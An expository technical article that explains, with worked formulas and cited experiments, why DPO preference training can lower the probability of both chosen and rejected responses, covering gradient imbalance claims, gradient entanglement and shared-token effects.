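# Why preference training can lower the probability of good responses: gradient asymmetry, the squeezing effect and embedding similarity

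## How the probability of a chosen response can fall

Preference training is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons. In earlier stages, it learns by imitating single texts. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses. The response that a human or AI rater marked as better is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response.

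Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on such pairs without a separate model that scores responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and described its update as raising the likelihood of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. But training often lowers the probability of both responses, even as the loss improves.

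Before DPO, developers usually run supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains the model to raise the probability of given responses, sometimes the chosen responses from the same preference data. DPO then starts from the finetuned weights and measures all change against a frozen copy of them, called the reference model.

A response is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it, and off-policy if it came from people, another model or an existing dataset. In the original recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the SFT model writes both responses in a pair. For public datasets with responses from elsewhere, they advised SFT on the chosen responses first, to narrow the gap between the reference model and whatever produced the data. Responses that the model wrote before training also become more off-policy as the model changes.

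### A loss that depends on a difference

DPO compares how far each response has moved from the reference model. Write π for the probability that the current model gives a response to the prompt, and π_ref for the reference model's probability. The margin m of a pair is

m = β [ (log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)) − (log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)) ]

and the loss on that pair is

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

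Logarithms here are natural. The constant β is positive and commonly set to 0.1. In the objective from which DPO is derived, β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, a larger β means that a smaller change in the model produces the same margin.

The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). Because the reference model is frozen, m changes only through the two log-probabilities of the current model, so the chain rule gives the gradient

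∇loss = −β σ(−m) (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)).

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The bracket sets the direction of the update. Its first term raises the log-probability of the chosen response, and its second lowers that of the rejected one. An update that lowers the log-probability of a given response is called a negative gradient. The factor σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at the start of training, when the model and its reference agree and m is zero. It falls to 0.12 when m reaches 2 and rises to 0.88 when m is −2, where the model orders the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The factor β scales the whole update.

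Nothing in the loss fixes where either log-probability should end up. Take a pair in which both responses start at a log-probability of −100, with β at 0.1:

| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −90 | −110 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Only the rejected response falls | −100 | −120 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Both fall, the rejected one further | −110 | −130 | 2 | 0.127 |

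The last three rows have the same loss because the loss depends only on the difference, but in the last row the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less probable (e^10). Real training runs can look much like that row. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. Between the first epoch and the last, the chosen log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and the rejected one from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap between them grew by 117. Training can also resemble the row in which the chosen response's probability doesn't change, at least when developers add an SFT term to the loss. With such a term, Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, found that the chosen response's probability stayed nearly flat and that the fall of the rejected one accounted for more than 96% of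 the margin.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss approaches its minimum as the probability of the rejected response goes to zero, even if the probability of the chosen response stays fixed at any value above zero, however small. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise explains that DPO optimizes a relative margin and does not directly constrain absolute likelihoods or how probability spreads over other outputs.

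The loss therefore permits the probabilities of both responses to fall, but that doesn't explain why training would lower both. The row where the chosen response's probability rises has an equally low loss and looks like the more natural result of the update. Explaining the joint fall requires looking at how an update changes probabilities.

### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities:

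p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens. Small changes per token can therefore add up to a large change over a long response. If a response of 200 tokens has a log-probability of −100, its typical token has a probability of about 0.61. If the log-probability falls to −110, the typical token's probability falls to about 0.58. The response is then about 22,000 times less probable, though the typical token has lost only about 5% of its probability.

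The effect of an update on one token follows from the logarithm of the softmax. For a token y,

log p_y = z_y − log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The derivative with respect to z_y is 1 − p_y, and the derivative with respect to any other logit z_k is −p_k. In vector form the gradient is

e_y − p,

where e_y has a 1 in the position of token y and zeros elsewhere, and p is the vector of all token probabilities. Its entries sum to zero. To raise the log-probability of y, gradient descent pushes the logit of y up and every other logit down, in proportion to how probable each token already is. A negative gradient does the reverse: it pushes the logit of y down and all others up, the most probable ones most.

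When both responses are single tokens, c and r, after the same prompt, the bracket in the DPO gradient becomes (e_c − p) − (e_r − p), which simplifies to e_c − e_r because the two copies of p cancel. The update therefore raises the logit of c, lowers the logit of r and leaves the other logits unchanged. With three tokens at probabilities 0.5 (chosen), 0.3 (rejected) and 0.2, a step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.81, 0.07 and 0.12. The chosen token always gains probability in this setting, because its logit is the only one that rises.

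So a softmax whose logits can move independently does not produce the effect. In a real network, the logits all depend on the same parameters, and changing those parameters to lower one token's logit after one text also moves the logits of other tokens after other texts. In longer responses, the cancellation also breaks down after the first difference between them, because the later tokens no longer follow the same text.

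The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so if both responses in a pair lose probability, the other responses must together gain the same amount. Cho and colleagues plotted the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Suppose that training lowers these to 0.3 and 0.01. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, while the total probability of all other responses rises from 0.5 to 0.69.

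A single response of realistic length has a negligible amount of probability to lose. A log-probability of −100, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 10^−44. The fall matters because it may be a sign that the many responses similar to the chosen one are also becoming less likely, and together they can hold a large share of the total probability.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the phenomenon likelihood displacement and gave it a definition. Let training on n preference pairs succeed in the sense that the preference loss is lower at the end than at the start. Likelihood displacement has occurred if

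(1/n) Σ log π_end(chosen) < (1/n) Σ log π_start(chosen),

where the sum runs over the pairs and "start" means the model just before preference training, usually the SFT model. For a single pair the test is the same without the average. The average can hide a good deal. Long responses, with their larger log-probabilities, count for more than short ones, and a few steep falls can outweigh many small gains.

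Displacement is not always harmful. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they say the same thing in other words. They call it catastrophic if those responses are substantially worse, such as ones that mean the opposite, or that comply with an unsafe request when the chosen response was a refusal. To tell the two apart, researchers need to look at which responses gained probability, and the plots of chosen and rejected log-probabilities in most papers don't show this.

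The definition compares a response's probability at the start and end of training, so it excludes a case that papers often call by the same name. A chosen response's probability can rise early in training and then fall partway back, which leaves it higher than it was at the start. Papers usually plot an "implicit reward", which is β times the log-probability gain over the reference model. Since DPO begins at the reference model, this reward begins at zero. A negative reward therefore means that the response has become less probable since the start, while a reward that declines but stays positive has only fallen from a peak.

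### What researchers observed

Early in 2024, Pal and colleagues reported in *Smaug* that the probability of chosen responses could fall during preference training. Two other groups published their own measurements that April. One of them, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), credited Pal's group with the observation in *From r to Q*. They trained Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts. When they ran SFT before DPO, the rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell below zero while the gap between them widened. When they skipped SFT, the chosen rewards stayed above zero.

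They also offered a reason to expect the fall. The average of log π − log π_ref over responses sampled from the reference model is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_ref to π, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. This average is negative whenever the models differ. For example, if two equally likely responses move to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, one gains 0.47 in log-probability and the other loses 0.92, for an average of −0.22. If SFT has made the reference model reproduce the distribution of chosen responses, then any training method that changes the model's distribution must lower the average log-probability of chosen responses.

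Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, replied that typical pipelines do not meet this condition, and that the probability of chosen responses often falls anyway. Razin and colleagues later found that it also fell in models that had not undergone SFT. The argument is mathematically correct, but it covers a special case and describes where training ends without identifying the updates that lead there.

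Tajwar and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen response can fall or rise. On held-out pairs, the log-probabilities of both responses fell for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the AlpacaFarm dataset. For Mistral-7B on the UltraFeedback dataset, the log-probability of the chosen response rose and that of the rejected one fell. They attributed the difference to sufficient model capacity and to the data, since UltraFeedback often pairs responses from models of different ability, whose texts differ more in meaning. The two runs differed in model, data and starting point, so comparing them does not establish which of these mattered. In a small artificial problem, where the group could vary one thing at a time, the probability of the chosen response rose when there were few prompts and fell when there were many, and the lost probability went to responses outside the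 data.

Work from 2026 finds both forms of the fall in larger and newer models. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, and the average chosen response became less probable than it was before training. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. Over the same run, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch and 34.7% after four. The loss of probability may have made the summaries worse, but four epochs on one dataset can damage a model in other ways too.

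In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the other form in InternVL3, a family of models that take images as well as text. They trained on about 320,000 pairs with β at 0.1. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose at first, declined markedly after about step 1,000 and ended near +2, while the rejected reward fell to about −25. The rejected response therefore accounts for about 93% of the final margin of 27. The chosen responses still finished far more probable than they began, because a reward of +2 corresponds to a log-probability 20 higher than the reference model's. This is therefore not likelihood displacement as defined above, although Huang and colleagues call it that. The reversal partway through training also needs explaining, but the explanation may not apply to responses whose probability falls from the first epoch.

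Researchers have proposed a growing number of causes since 2024. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists similarity between the two responses, the SFT model that training starts from, the number of training samples, limited model capacity, and the squeezing effect, in which a negative gradient on an unlikely token concentrates probability on the model's most likely token. These causes are hard to compare because they bear on two different questions: why the chosen response loses probability even though one of the two terms in every update pushes it up, and which responses receive the probability it loses.

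## Does the rejected response dominate the DPO gradient?

One proposed reason the chosen response loses probability is that the loss pushes harder on the rejected response. Feng, Qin and colleagues derived this imbalance in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024), and later papers have repeatedly returned to the idea. Cho and colleagues, for example, argue that DPO fails to raise the probability of chosen responses because rejected responses have the dominant influence on the loss. Feng and colleagues' derivation is correct, but the way it measures the push does not carry over to training a network.

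### The imbalance between two probabilities

Feng and colleagues describe a pair by two ratios. Let x1 be the chosen response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, and let x2 be the same ratio for the rejected response. Both equal 1 at the start of training. The margin is then β(log x1 − log x2), and the loss becomes

loss = −log [ x1^β / (x1^β + x2^β) ].

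Its derivatives with respect to the two ratios are

∂loss/∂x1 = −β x2^β / [ x1 (x1^β + x2^β) ]

∂loss/∂x2 = β x2^β / [ x2 (x1^β + x2^β) ].

The fraction x2^β / (x1^β + x2^β) is the weight σ(−m) from the DPO gradient, so the derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 simplify to −βσ(−m)/x1 and βσ(−m)/x2. The first is therefore x2/x1 times the second in magnitude.

If the chosen response has become 20% more probable than under the reference model (x1 = 1.2) and the rejected response has lost 70% of its probability (x2 = 0.3), the ratio is 0.3/1.2, or 0.25. With β at 0.1, the two derivatives are about −0.039 and 0.155. Feng and colleagues argued from a case like this, with x1 above 1 and x2 below 1, and concluded that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones, and that the imbalance grows as training succeeds. But the ratio is below 1 whenever x2 is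 smaller than x1, including when both responses have lost probability and the rejected one has lost proportionally more.

Feng and colleagues also drew the derivatives as arrows on a plane with the probabilities of the two responses as its axes and the reference model's probabilities set to 1. Where the chosen response is unlikely and the rejected one likely, the arrows point mainly toward a higher probability for the chosen response. Where both are likely, the arrows are short, which suggests slow progress. Where the rejected response is already unlikely, the arrows point mainly toward an even lower probability for it. SFT determines where a model starts on this plane, and they offered this as the reason DPO works poorly after poor SFT. They left experiments to future work.

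The derivative with respect to x1 is negative everywhere on the plane, so a gradient descent step always raises x1. Taken alone, the analysis therefore predicts that the probability of the chosen response rises slowly, not that it falls. Feng and colleagues added only an informal remark that if the two responses are nearly the same text, the push on the rejected one partly counteracts the push on the chosen one. *AdaDPO* (2026) uses the same ratio and gives an example in which probabilities of 0.10 for the chosen response and 0.02 for the rejected one make the signal on the rejected response five times stronger. It treats this imbalance as distinct from likelihood displacement, which concerns the absolute level of each probability rather than how fast the two change relative to each other.

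### The 3D-properties

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to explain why the probability of good responses falls, and tested the explanation. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, a degradation of DPO into merely suppressing them, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the training data.

They differentiated the loss with respect to the plain probabilities and found the same imbalance. The rejected response's derivative is π(chosen)/π(rejected) times as large as the chosen response's. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the chosen derivative shrinks in proportion to π(rejected)^β, while the rejected derivative grows without bound, in proportion to π(rejected)^(β−1). With β at 0.1, a further ten-billion-fold fall in the rejected probability makes the chosen derivative ten times smaller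 and the rejected derivative a billion times larger.

In the analysis so far, the probability of the chosen response only rises. Yan and colleagues give a verbal argument for why it can fall. Once the chosen response has lost its upward push, they reason, it is likely to fall along with the rejected response because the two share many tokens and patterns. Other responses then gain the lost probability.

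The first test used a toy model, a three-layer network that takes one of four prompts and outputs probabilities for 10 responses. Four of these were chosen responses, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the preference data. In the main run, every chosen and rejected response started at a probability of 0.12, which left a total of 0.04 for the two unseen ones. At first the chosen responses gained probability while the rejected ones lost it. Later the chosen responses also lost probability, and the unseen ones gained it.

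Yan and colleagues imitated off-policy data by lowering the starting probability of the chosen responses, the rejected responses or both to 0.02. The effects were mildest when both started at 0.12, and the best response then peaked at a probability of about 0.6. In their explanation, a rejected response that starts with a higher probability takes longer to reach the region where its derivative explodes.

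The toy model reproduces the rise and later fall in the chosen response's probability, but it does not isolate the imbalance as the cause. If the logits were independent, training would always raise that probability. The fall must therefore come through the parameters that the prompts and responses share, which the derivatives with respect to probability leave out.

For the test on language models, Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, two Chinese-English models, on problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The 33B model wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst, giving 5,826 pairs. For off-policy data, they used the benchmark's own solutions as chosen responses and answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as rejected ones. Each run lasted one epoch with β = 0.1. The table gives the change in average log-probability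 per token and the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks. Before DPO, that share was 6.0% for the 13B model and 25.7% for the 33B model.

| Model | Source of chosen | Source of rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Full marks after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.050 | −0.059 | 7.9% |
| 13B | Benchmark | Baichuan2-33B | +0.051 | −0.306 | 4.8% |
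| 13B | Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 4.3% |
| 13B | Benchmark | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 3.2% |
| 33B | Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9% |
| 33B | Benchmark | Baichuan2-33B | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2% |
| 33B | Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2% |
| 33B | Benchmark | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6% |

The rejected response's probability moved further than the chosen one's in seven of the eight runs, as the first of the three properties predicts. The results fit much less well with the explanation that a collapse in the rejected response's probability lowers the chosen one's. On that explanation, the chosen response should have lost probability in the runs where the rejected response dropped steeply, but it rose in those runs. It fell only in the two runs where Baichuan2-33B wrote both responses, and the rejected response fell least in those two.

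The fall in the 13B model is small per token, but it adds up to 10 in log-probability over a 200-token response. It did no visible harm, since for both models the run in which the chosen response became less likely also had the best mathematics score.

Yan and colleagues attribute the good scores of these runs to the slow decline in the rejected response's probability. For the 33B model, the less that probability fell, the higher the score. Among the other three 13B runs, the relationship is reversed. The 13B results are also harder to interpret because that model trained on the 33B model's answers. Yan and colleagues treat these answers as approximately on-policy for both models, but the 13B model gave a typical token in the chosen answers a probability of about 0.40, compared with 0.70 for the 33B model.

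### From probabilities to parameters

Training does not adjust probabilities directly. It adjusts the network's parameters, and the effect of a small parameter change on a probability depends on how large that probability already is. The gradient of any probability satisfies ∇π = π ∇log π. When the chain rule carries the derivative for the rejected response through to the parameters, it gives

[βσ(−m) / π(rejected)] × [π(rejected) ∇log π(rejected)] = βσ(−m) ∇log π(rejected).

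The factor 1/π(rejected), which made the derivative explode, cancels, and so does the matching factor for the chosen response. This leaves the ordinary DPO gradient, in which ∇log π(chosen) and ∇log π(rejected) have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. Both coefficients shrink as the margin grows, and at a margin of 2 they are 24% of their starting value.

So the imbalance depends on the choice of coordinates, the variables we differentiate the loss with respect to. In the earlier example, x1 is 1.2, x2 is 0.3 and β is 0.1. If gradient descent could move the two ratios directly, a step of size 1 would raise x1 by 0.039 and lower x2 by 0.155. If it moved their logarithms instead, the same step size would raise log x1 and lower log x2 by 0.047, which would raise x1 by 0.057 and lower x2 by 0.014. The loss and the starting point are the same, but the rejected response's ratio moves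 about four times as far as the chosen response's in the first case and about a quarter as far in the second. Neither case describes a real network, where both ratios depend on shared parameters.

Two plots that Yan and colleagues (2025) offer as support show the same dependence on 1/π, since both show derivatives with respect to probability. In the toy-model plot, from the conference version of the paper, the derivative axis reaches 10^38 and the probability axis reaches down to 10^−38. These limits are reciprocals, as expected from the factor 1/π. In the plot for the run in which Baichuan2-33B wrote both responses, the rejected derivative rises during training while the chosen derivative barely changes. When a rejected response's probability falls sharply, its 1/π factor rises sharply, so the rise in the plot mostly reflects that fall.

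The choice of coordinates also affects how Yan and colleagues compare DPO with reward models. A reward model is a separate network that scores responses, trained on preference pairs with a loss of the same shape as DPO's. Yan and colleagues show that the derivatives of this loss with respect to the scores of the preferred and rejected responses are equal and opposite, and conclude that reward models lack the 3D-properties. But DPO's counterpart to a score is the implicit reward, and the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the two implicit rewards, −σ(−m) and σ(−m), are also equal and opposite. The contrast arises because the comparison uses scores for reward models and probabilities for DPO.

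In their experiments, the reward model's accuracy rose more steadily than DPO's. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model against a reward model, beat DPO on six of seven measures of poem and slogan writing. Those differences need some other explanation. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) draws a similar contrast. It derives the same ratio of probabilities for DPO and argues that PPO tends to focus more on the better responses.

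An appendix to the 3D-properties study comes close to the objection. In it, Yan and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the logits of single tokens, passing through the softmax. The same factor multiplies the chosen and rejected sides, and they conclude that the two gradients are "at the same scale level" and that DPO may not cause numerical instability in the generation of a single token. When the rejected response is very unlikely, that factor is approximately βσ(−m), the shared coefficient in the DPO gradient. They maintain that the 3D-properties still matter when token probabilities combine over a whole response. But the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is also a sum, and every token in both responses has the same coefficient, which means that adding up the tokens does not bring back the factor 1/π.

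The claim of an exploding gradient has appeared again since this appendix. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) writes the DPO gradient with respect to the parameters, with a term ∇π/π for each response, and states that the gradient's norm becomes extremely large as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. It uses this to explain why the chosen response's probability falls. But ∇π/π is ∇log π, and ∇π shrinks along with π, so a small π does not by itself make the term large.

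### Unlikely tokens have larger gradients

An imbalance can still arise, because the gradients ∇log π(chosen) and ∇log π(rejected) can differ in size even though their coefficients do not. The size of a gradient is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a single token y, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits is e_y − p, so its norm is

√[ (1 − p_y)² + Σ_{k≠y} p_k² ].

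Suppose a chosen token has a probability of 0.9 and one other token has the remaining 0.1. The entries of the gradient are 0.1 and −0.1, and its norm is about 0.14. Now suppose a rejected token, following different text, has a probability of 0.01, while two other tokens have 0.9 and 0.09. The entries are 0.99, −0.9 and −0.09, and the norm is about 1.34, more than nine times as large. The norm is larger for the rejected token because its probability is much further from 1.

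In this version of the claim, unlike the original, the norm for a single token has an upper limit of √2, or about 1.41. As the token's probability approaches zero, its norm approaches a value between 1, when the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens, and √2, when one other token holds all of it.

Even a bounded difference in gradient norm can make log-probabilities change at very different rates. When a small step follows a token's own gradient, its log-probability changes in proportion to the square of the norm. For the two tokens above, the squares are 0.02 and 1.80, so with equal coefficients and logits that move independently, the rejected token's log-probability falls 90 times as fast as the chosen token's rises. The chosen response's log-probability also can't rise above zero, while the rejected response's can fall without limit. Even without an exploding gradient,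 these two facts help to explain why the rejected response so often accounts for most of the margin, as it did in the image-and-text models that Huang and colleagues trained.

The less likely tokens get the larger gradient, and these need not be the rejected ones. When the chosen response comes from a benchmark and the model wrote the rejected response itself, the chosen tokens are usually less likely. In a 33B Baichuan2 run of this kind, the chosen response started at a log-probability of −1.43 per token and the rejected one at −0.35, and the chosen response then moved more than twice as far. This was the only one of the eight runs in which the chosen response moved further. In the 13B run, the chosen response also started out less likely (−1.68 against −0.92), but the rejected response moved about six times as far. The size of the logit gradients is evidently not enough to predict which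 response moves more.

The imbalance may also be modest over a whole response. In the earlier pair, the log-probability falls from −100 to −110 for the chosen response and from −100 to −130 for the rejected one. For simplicity, we assume that each response has 200 equally probable tokens and that one alternative token holds the rest of the probability at each position. The norm per token then starts at 0.56 for both responses and rises to 0.60 for the chosen one and 0.68 for the rejected one. The weight σ(−m) falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so the rejected term ends at about 29% of its starting size. In real responses, a few very unlikely tokens can contribute most of the norm, so the two sides may differ by more than in this example, but the falling weight still counteracts growth in the rejected term.

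### Measurements during training

The size of the gradient on the logits is only a rough guide to its size on the parameters, because the network can amplify some changes and shrink others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, measured the parameter gradients directly. They trained Pythia-2.8B with SFT on UltraChat-200k, then with DPO on UltraFeedback for two epochs at β = 0.1. Every 1,000 steps, they split the DPO gradient into the part that raises the chosen response's probability and the part that lowers the rejected one's, including the weight σ(−m) in both.

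The chosen part of the gradient was consistently larger than the rejected part, though the two stayed within the same order of magnitude throughout training. The same held when they ran DPO without SFT first. These measurements contradicted an explanation they had considered, that the chosen part dominates at first and then fades while the rejected part grows and takes over. The plots of derivatives with respect to probability show the opposite pattern, with the rejected side far exceeding the chosen one.

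These results come from one small model and one dataset, and Wang and colleagues do not report how the log-probabilities of the two responses changed in that run. They computed gradients over mini-batches of four pairs. Similar gradients add up and dissimilar ones partly cancel, so averaging could favor the chosen part if chosen responses resemble one another more than rejected ones do. The chosen part could therefore be larger after averaging even if the rejected gradient is larger in many individual pairs.

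Rare batches with extremely large gradients could also matter. Wang and colleagues excluded them when analyzing the direction of the updates, to imitate gradient clipping, a standard safeguard that scales down any update above a set size. Including them changed the DPO results notably. Clipping limits the damage from such a batch, but it scales both parts of the gradient equally, so any imbalance between them remains.

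The gradient's direction also matters, not only its size. Wang and colleagues took the fully trained model's answers to a separate set of prompts and tested, at each checkpoint, whether a step along the chosen or rejected part of the gradient would make those answers more likely. Early in training, the chosen part made them more likely and the rejected part made them less likely. From about step 3,500 the rejected part also made them more likely, and after about step 5,500 the chosen part made them less likely. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had by then overfitted to the chosen responses. In support, they report that the two parts did not switch roles when the test used answers to the training prompts instead.

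Removing the rejected part of the gradient during the first 3,000 steps, or the chosen part after step 6,000, led to worse or less stable results, even though each part was hindering the final answers at the time. Similar changes of role occurred with Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model. A part that switches from helping an answer to hindering it must have changed direction relative to that answer's own gradient, because a change in size alone can't reverse the sign of its effect. Likewise, whether an update lowers the probability of the chosen response depends on the norms of the chosen and rejected gradients and on their inner product, which measures how far they point the same way.

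## How one update can lower both responses

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, combined the two norms and the inner product in a pair of formulas that show when a DPO update lowers the chosen response's probability. They found that the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other response's gradient, and called this gradient entanglement.

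### Three possible outcomes

Write g_c for ∇log π(chosen) and g_r for ∇log π(rejected). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by C(g_c − g_r), where C = ηβσ(−m). When the parameters change by a small amount, a log-probability changes by approximately the inner product of its own gradient with that change. This first-order expansion gives

Δlog π(chosen) ≈ C (‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r)

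Δlog π(rejected) ≈ C (g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²).

The squared norm in the first formula is how much the chosen response would rise from its own gradient alone. The inner product is the amount subtracted from that rise by pushing down the rejected response. When the two gradients point in similar directions, lowering one response also lowers the other.

Suppose that the squared norms are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and that the inner product is 5. In units of C, the chosen log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4. Both responses become less probable, yet the gap between them grows by 3. Other values give other outcomes:

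| ‖g_c‖² | ‖g_r‖² | g_c·g_r | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | Chosen rises, rejected falls |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | Both fall |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | Both rise |

The chosen response becomes more likely if the inner product of g_c and g_r is smaller than ‖g_c‖², and the rejected response becomes less likely if it is smaller than ‖g_r‖². Both therefore move in the intended direction only when the inner product is smaller than both squared norms. The chosen response cannot fall while the rejected one rises, because the gap between them changes by C‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative.

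The inner product of the two gradients can't exceed the product of their norms, so it can exceed ‖g_c‖² only if the rejected gradient is larger than the chosen one. Similarity alone is therefore not enough to lower the probability of both responses. The cosine between the gradients must also be greater than ‖g_c‖/‖g_r‖. In the example, the cosine is 5/6, or about 0.83, and the ratio of norms is 2/3. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient was often the larger one in their runs.

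The formulas are only as accurate as the first-order expansion they rely on. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates that with a learning rate of 10^−5 and a gradient norm of about 1, the first-order term is of order 10^−5 and the neglected terms are of order 10^−10. That estimate suits plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer. These optimizers rescale each parameter's update so that most parameters move by roughly the learning rate, however small their gradients. In a model with a billion parameters, a step at the same learning rate could then have a norm of about 0.3, roughly 30,000 times that of the plain gradient descent step. The rescaling also changes the step's direction, so the plain inner product no longer measures the interaction exactly.

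### Responses that share tokens

Whether the gradients point the same way depends on the texts. Yuan and colleagues first proved a reassuring result for responses of one token. To produce a logit, the network computes a vector for the text so far, called the hidden embedding, and takes its inner product with a vector that belongs to the token, called the unembedding. Suppose that training changes only the unembeddings and leaves the hidden embedding h frozen. If the chosen and rejected tokens have probabilities p_c and p_r, the formulas become

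Δlog π(chosen) ≈ C ‖h‖² (1 − p_c + p_r)

Δlog π(rejected) ≈ −C ‖h‖² (1 + p_c − p_r).

The chosen token therefore always gains probability and the rejected one always loses it, just as when the logits move independently. With p_c at 0.5 and p_r at 0.3, their log-probabilities change by 0.8 and −1.2 in units of C‖h‖². The probabilities still move this way when the two gradients have a positive inner product, as they do when a third token has most of the probability and both gradients push it down. In practice, training also changes the layers that compute h, so neither result is guaranteed.

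For longer responses the result is less reassuring even in a simplified model. Yuan and colleagues considered two responses that are identical except for one token in the middle, and worked out the change at each position:

- Before the difference, the same tokens follow the same text, so the two gradients are identical and cancel. Nothing changes.
- At the difference, the situation is that of a one-token response, and the chosen token gains probability.
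- After the difference, the same tokens follow different texts, and the chosen response loses probability at each of them.

The loss at the later tokens can be calculated from the logit gradients. Let y be a later token that both responses contain. Write p for the vector of token probabilities after the chosen text and q for the one after the rejected text. The chosen gradient is e_y − p and the rejected gradient is e_y − q, so the update to the logits is

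(e_y − p) − (e_y − q) = q − p.

The two pushes on y itself cancel, leaving only the difference between the two predictions, q − p. If the model gives y a higher probability after the chosen text than after the rejected text, the entry of q − p for y is negative, and the update lowers the logit of y even though the chosen response contains it.

Suppose that y and two other tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 after the chosen text, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after the rejected text. The update changes their logits by −0.2, +0.15 and +0.05. The squared norm is 0.065 for the chosen gradient and 0.26 for the rejected one, and their inner product is 0.13. The log-probability of y therefore falls by 0.065 after the chosen text and by 0.13 after the rejected text. At the differing token, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 as before, the log-probability of the chosen response rose by 0.8. If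 the log-probability of every later token in the chosen response fell by the same 0.065, 13 such tokens would outweigh that gain and make the response less probable overall.

This result assumes that the starting model assigns the shared later tokens a higher probability after the chosen text than after the rejected text. SFT on the chosen responses makes that plausible, since it trains the model on exactly those continuations. If the probability is higher after the rejected text, the signs reverse and the shared tokens become more probable in both responses. The calculation also treats each position separately and assumes that a change to the logits after one text carries over in full to the same position after the other. With frozen embeddings, the size of the carryover depends on the inner product of the two hidden embeddings, so comparing embeddings can approximate a comparison of gradients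 with less computation.

The example also shows that the similarity of two whole responses can mislead. The gradients at the differing token have a negative inner product (−0.42), while every later token adds a positive one. Yuan and colleagues also describe how the inner product can be large and positive for whole responses but small or negative at single tokens. Shared tokens before the difference raise the inner product and both squared norms by equal amounts, which brings the cosine closer to 1 without affecting which way either response moves.

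Pal and colleagues had already observed in *Smaug* that the probability of the chosen response fell in datasets where the two responses differ by only a few edits, which fits this analysis. Yuan and colleagues ran a more controlled test by training GPT-2 small on sentiment classification, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. In some runs each response was just the label, and in others both labels were followed by the same shorter or longer suffix. With the label alone, the probability of the chosen response rose and that of the rejected response fell. With a suffix, the gradients of the two responses became more alike, and the probability of the chosen response fell.

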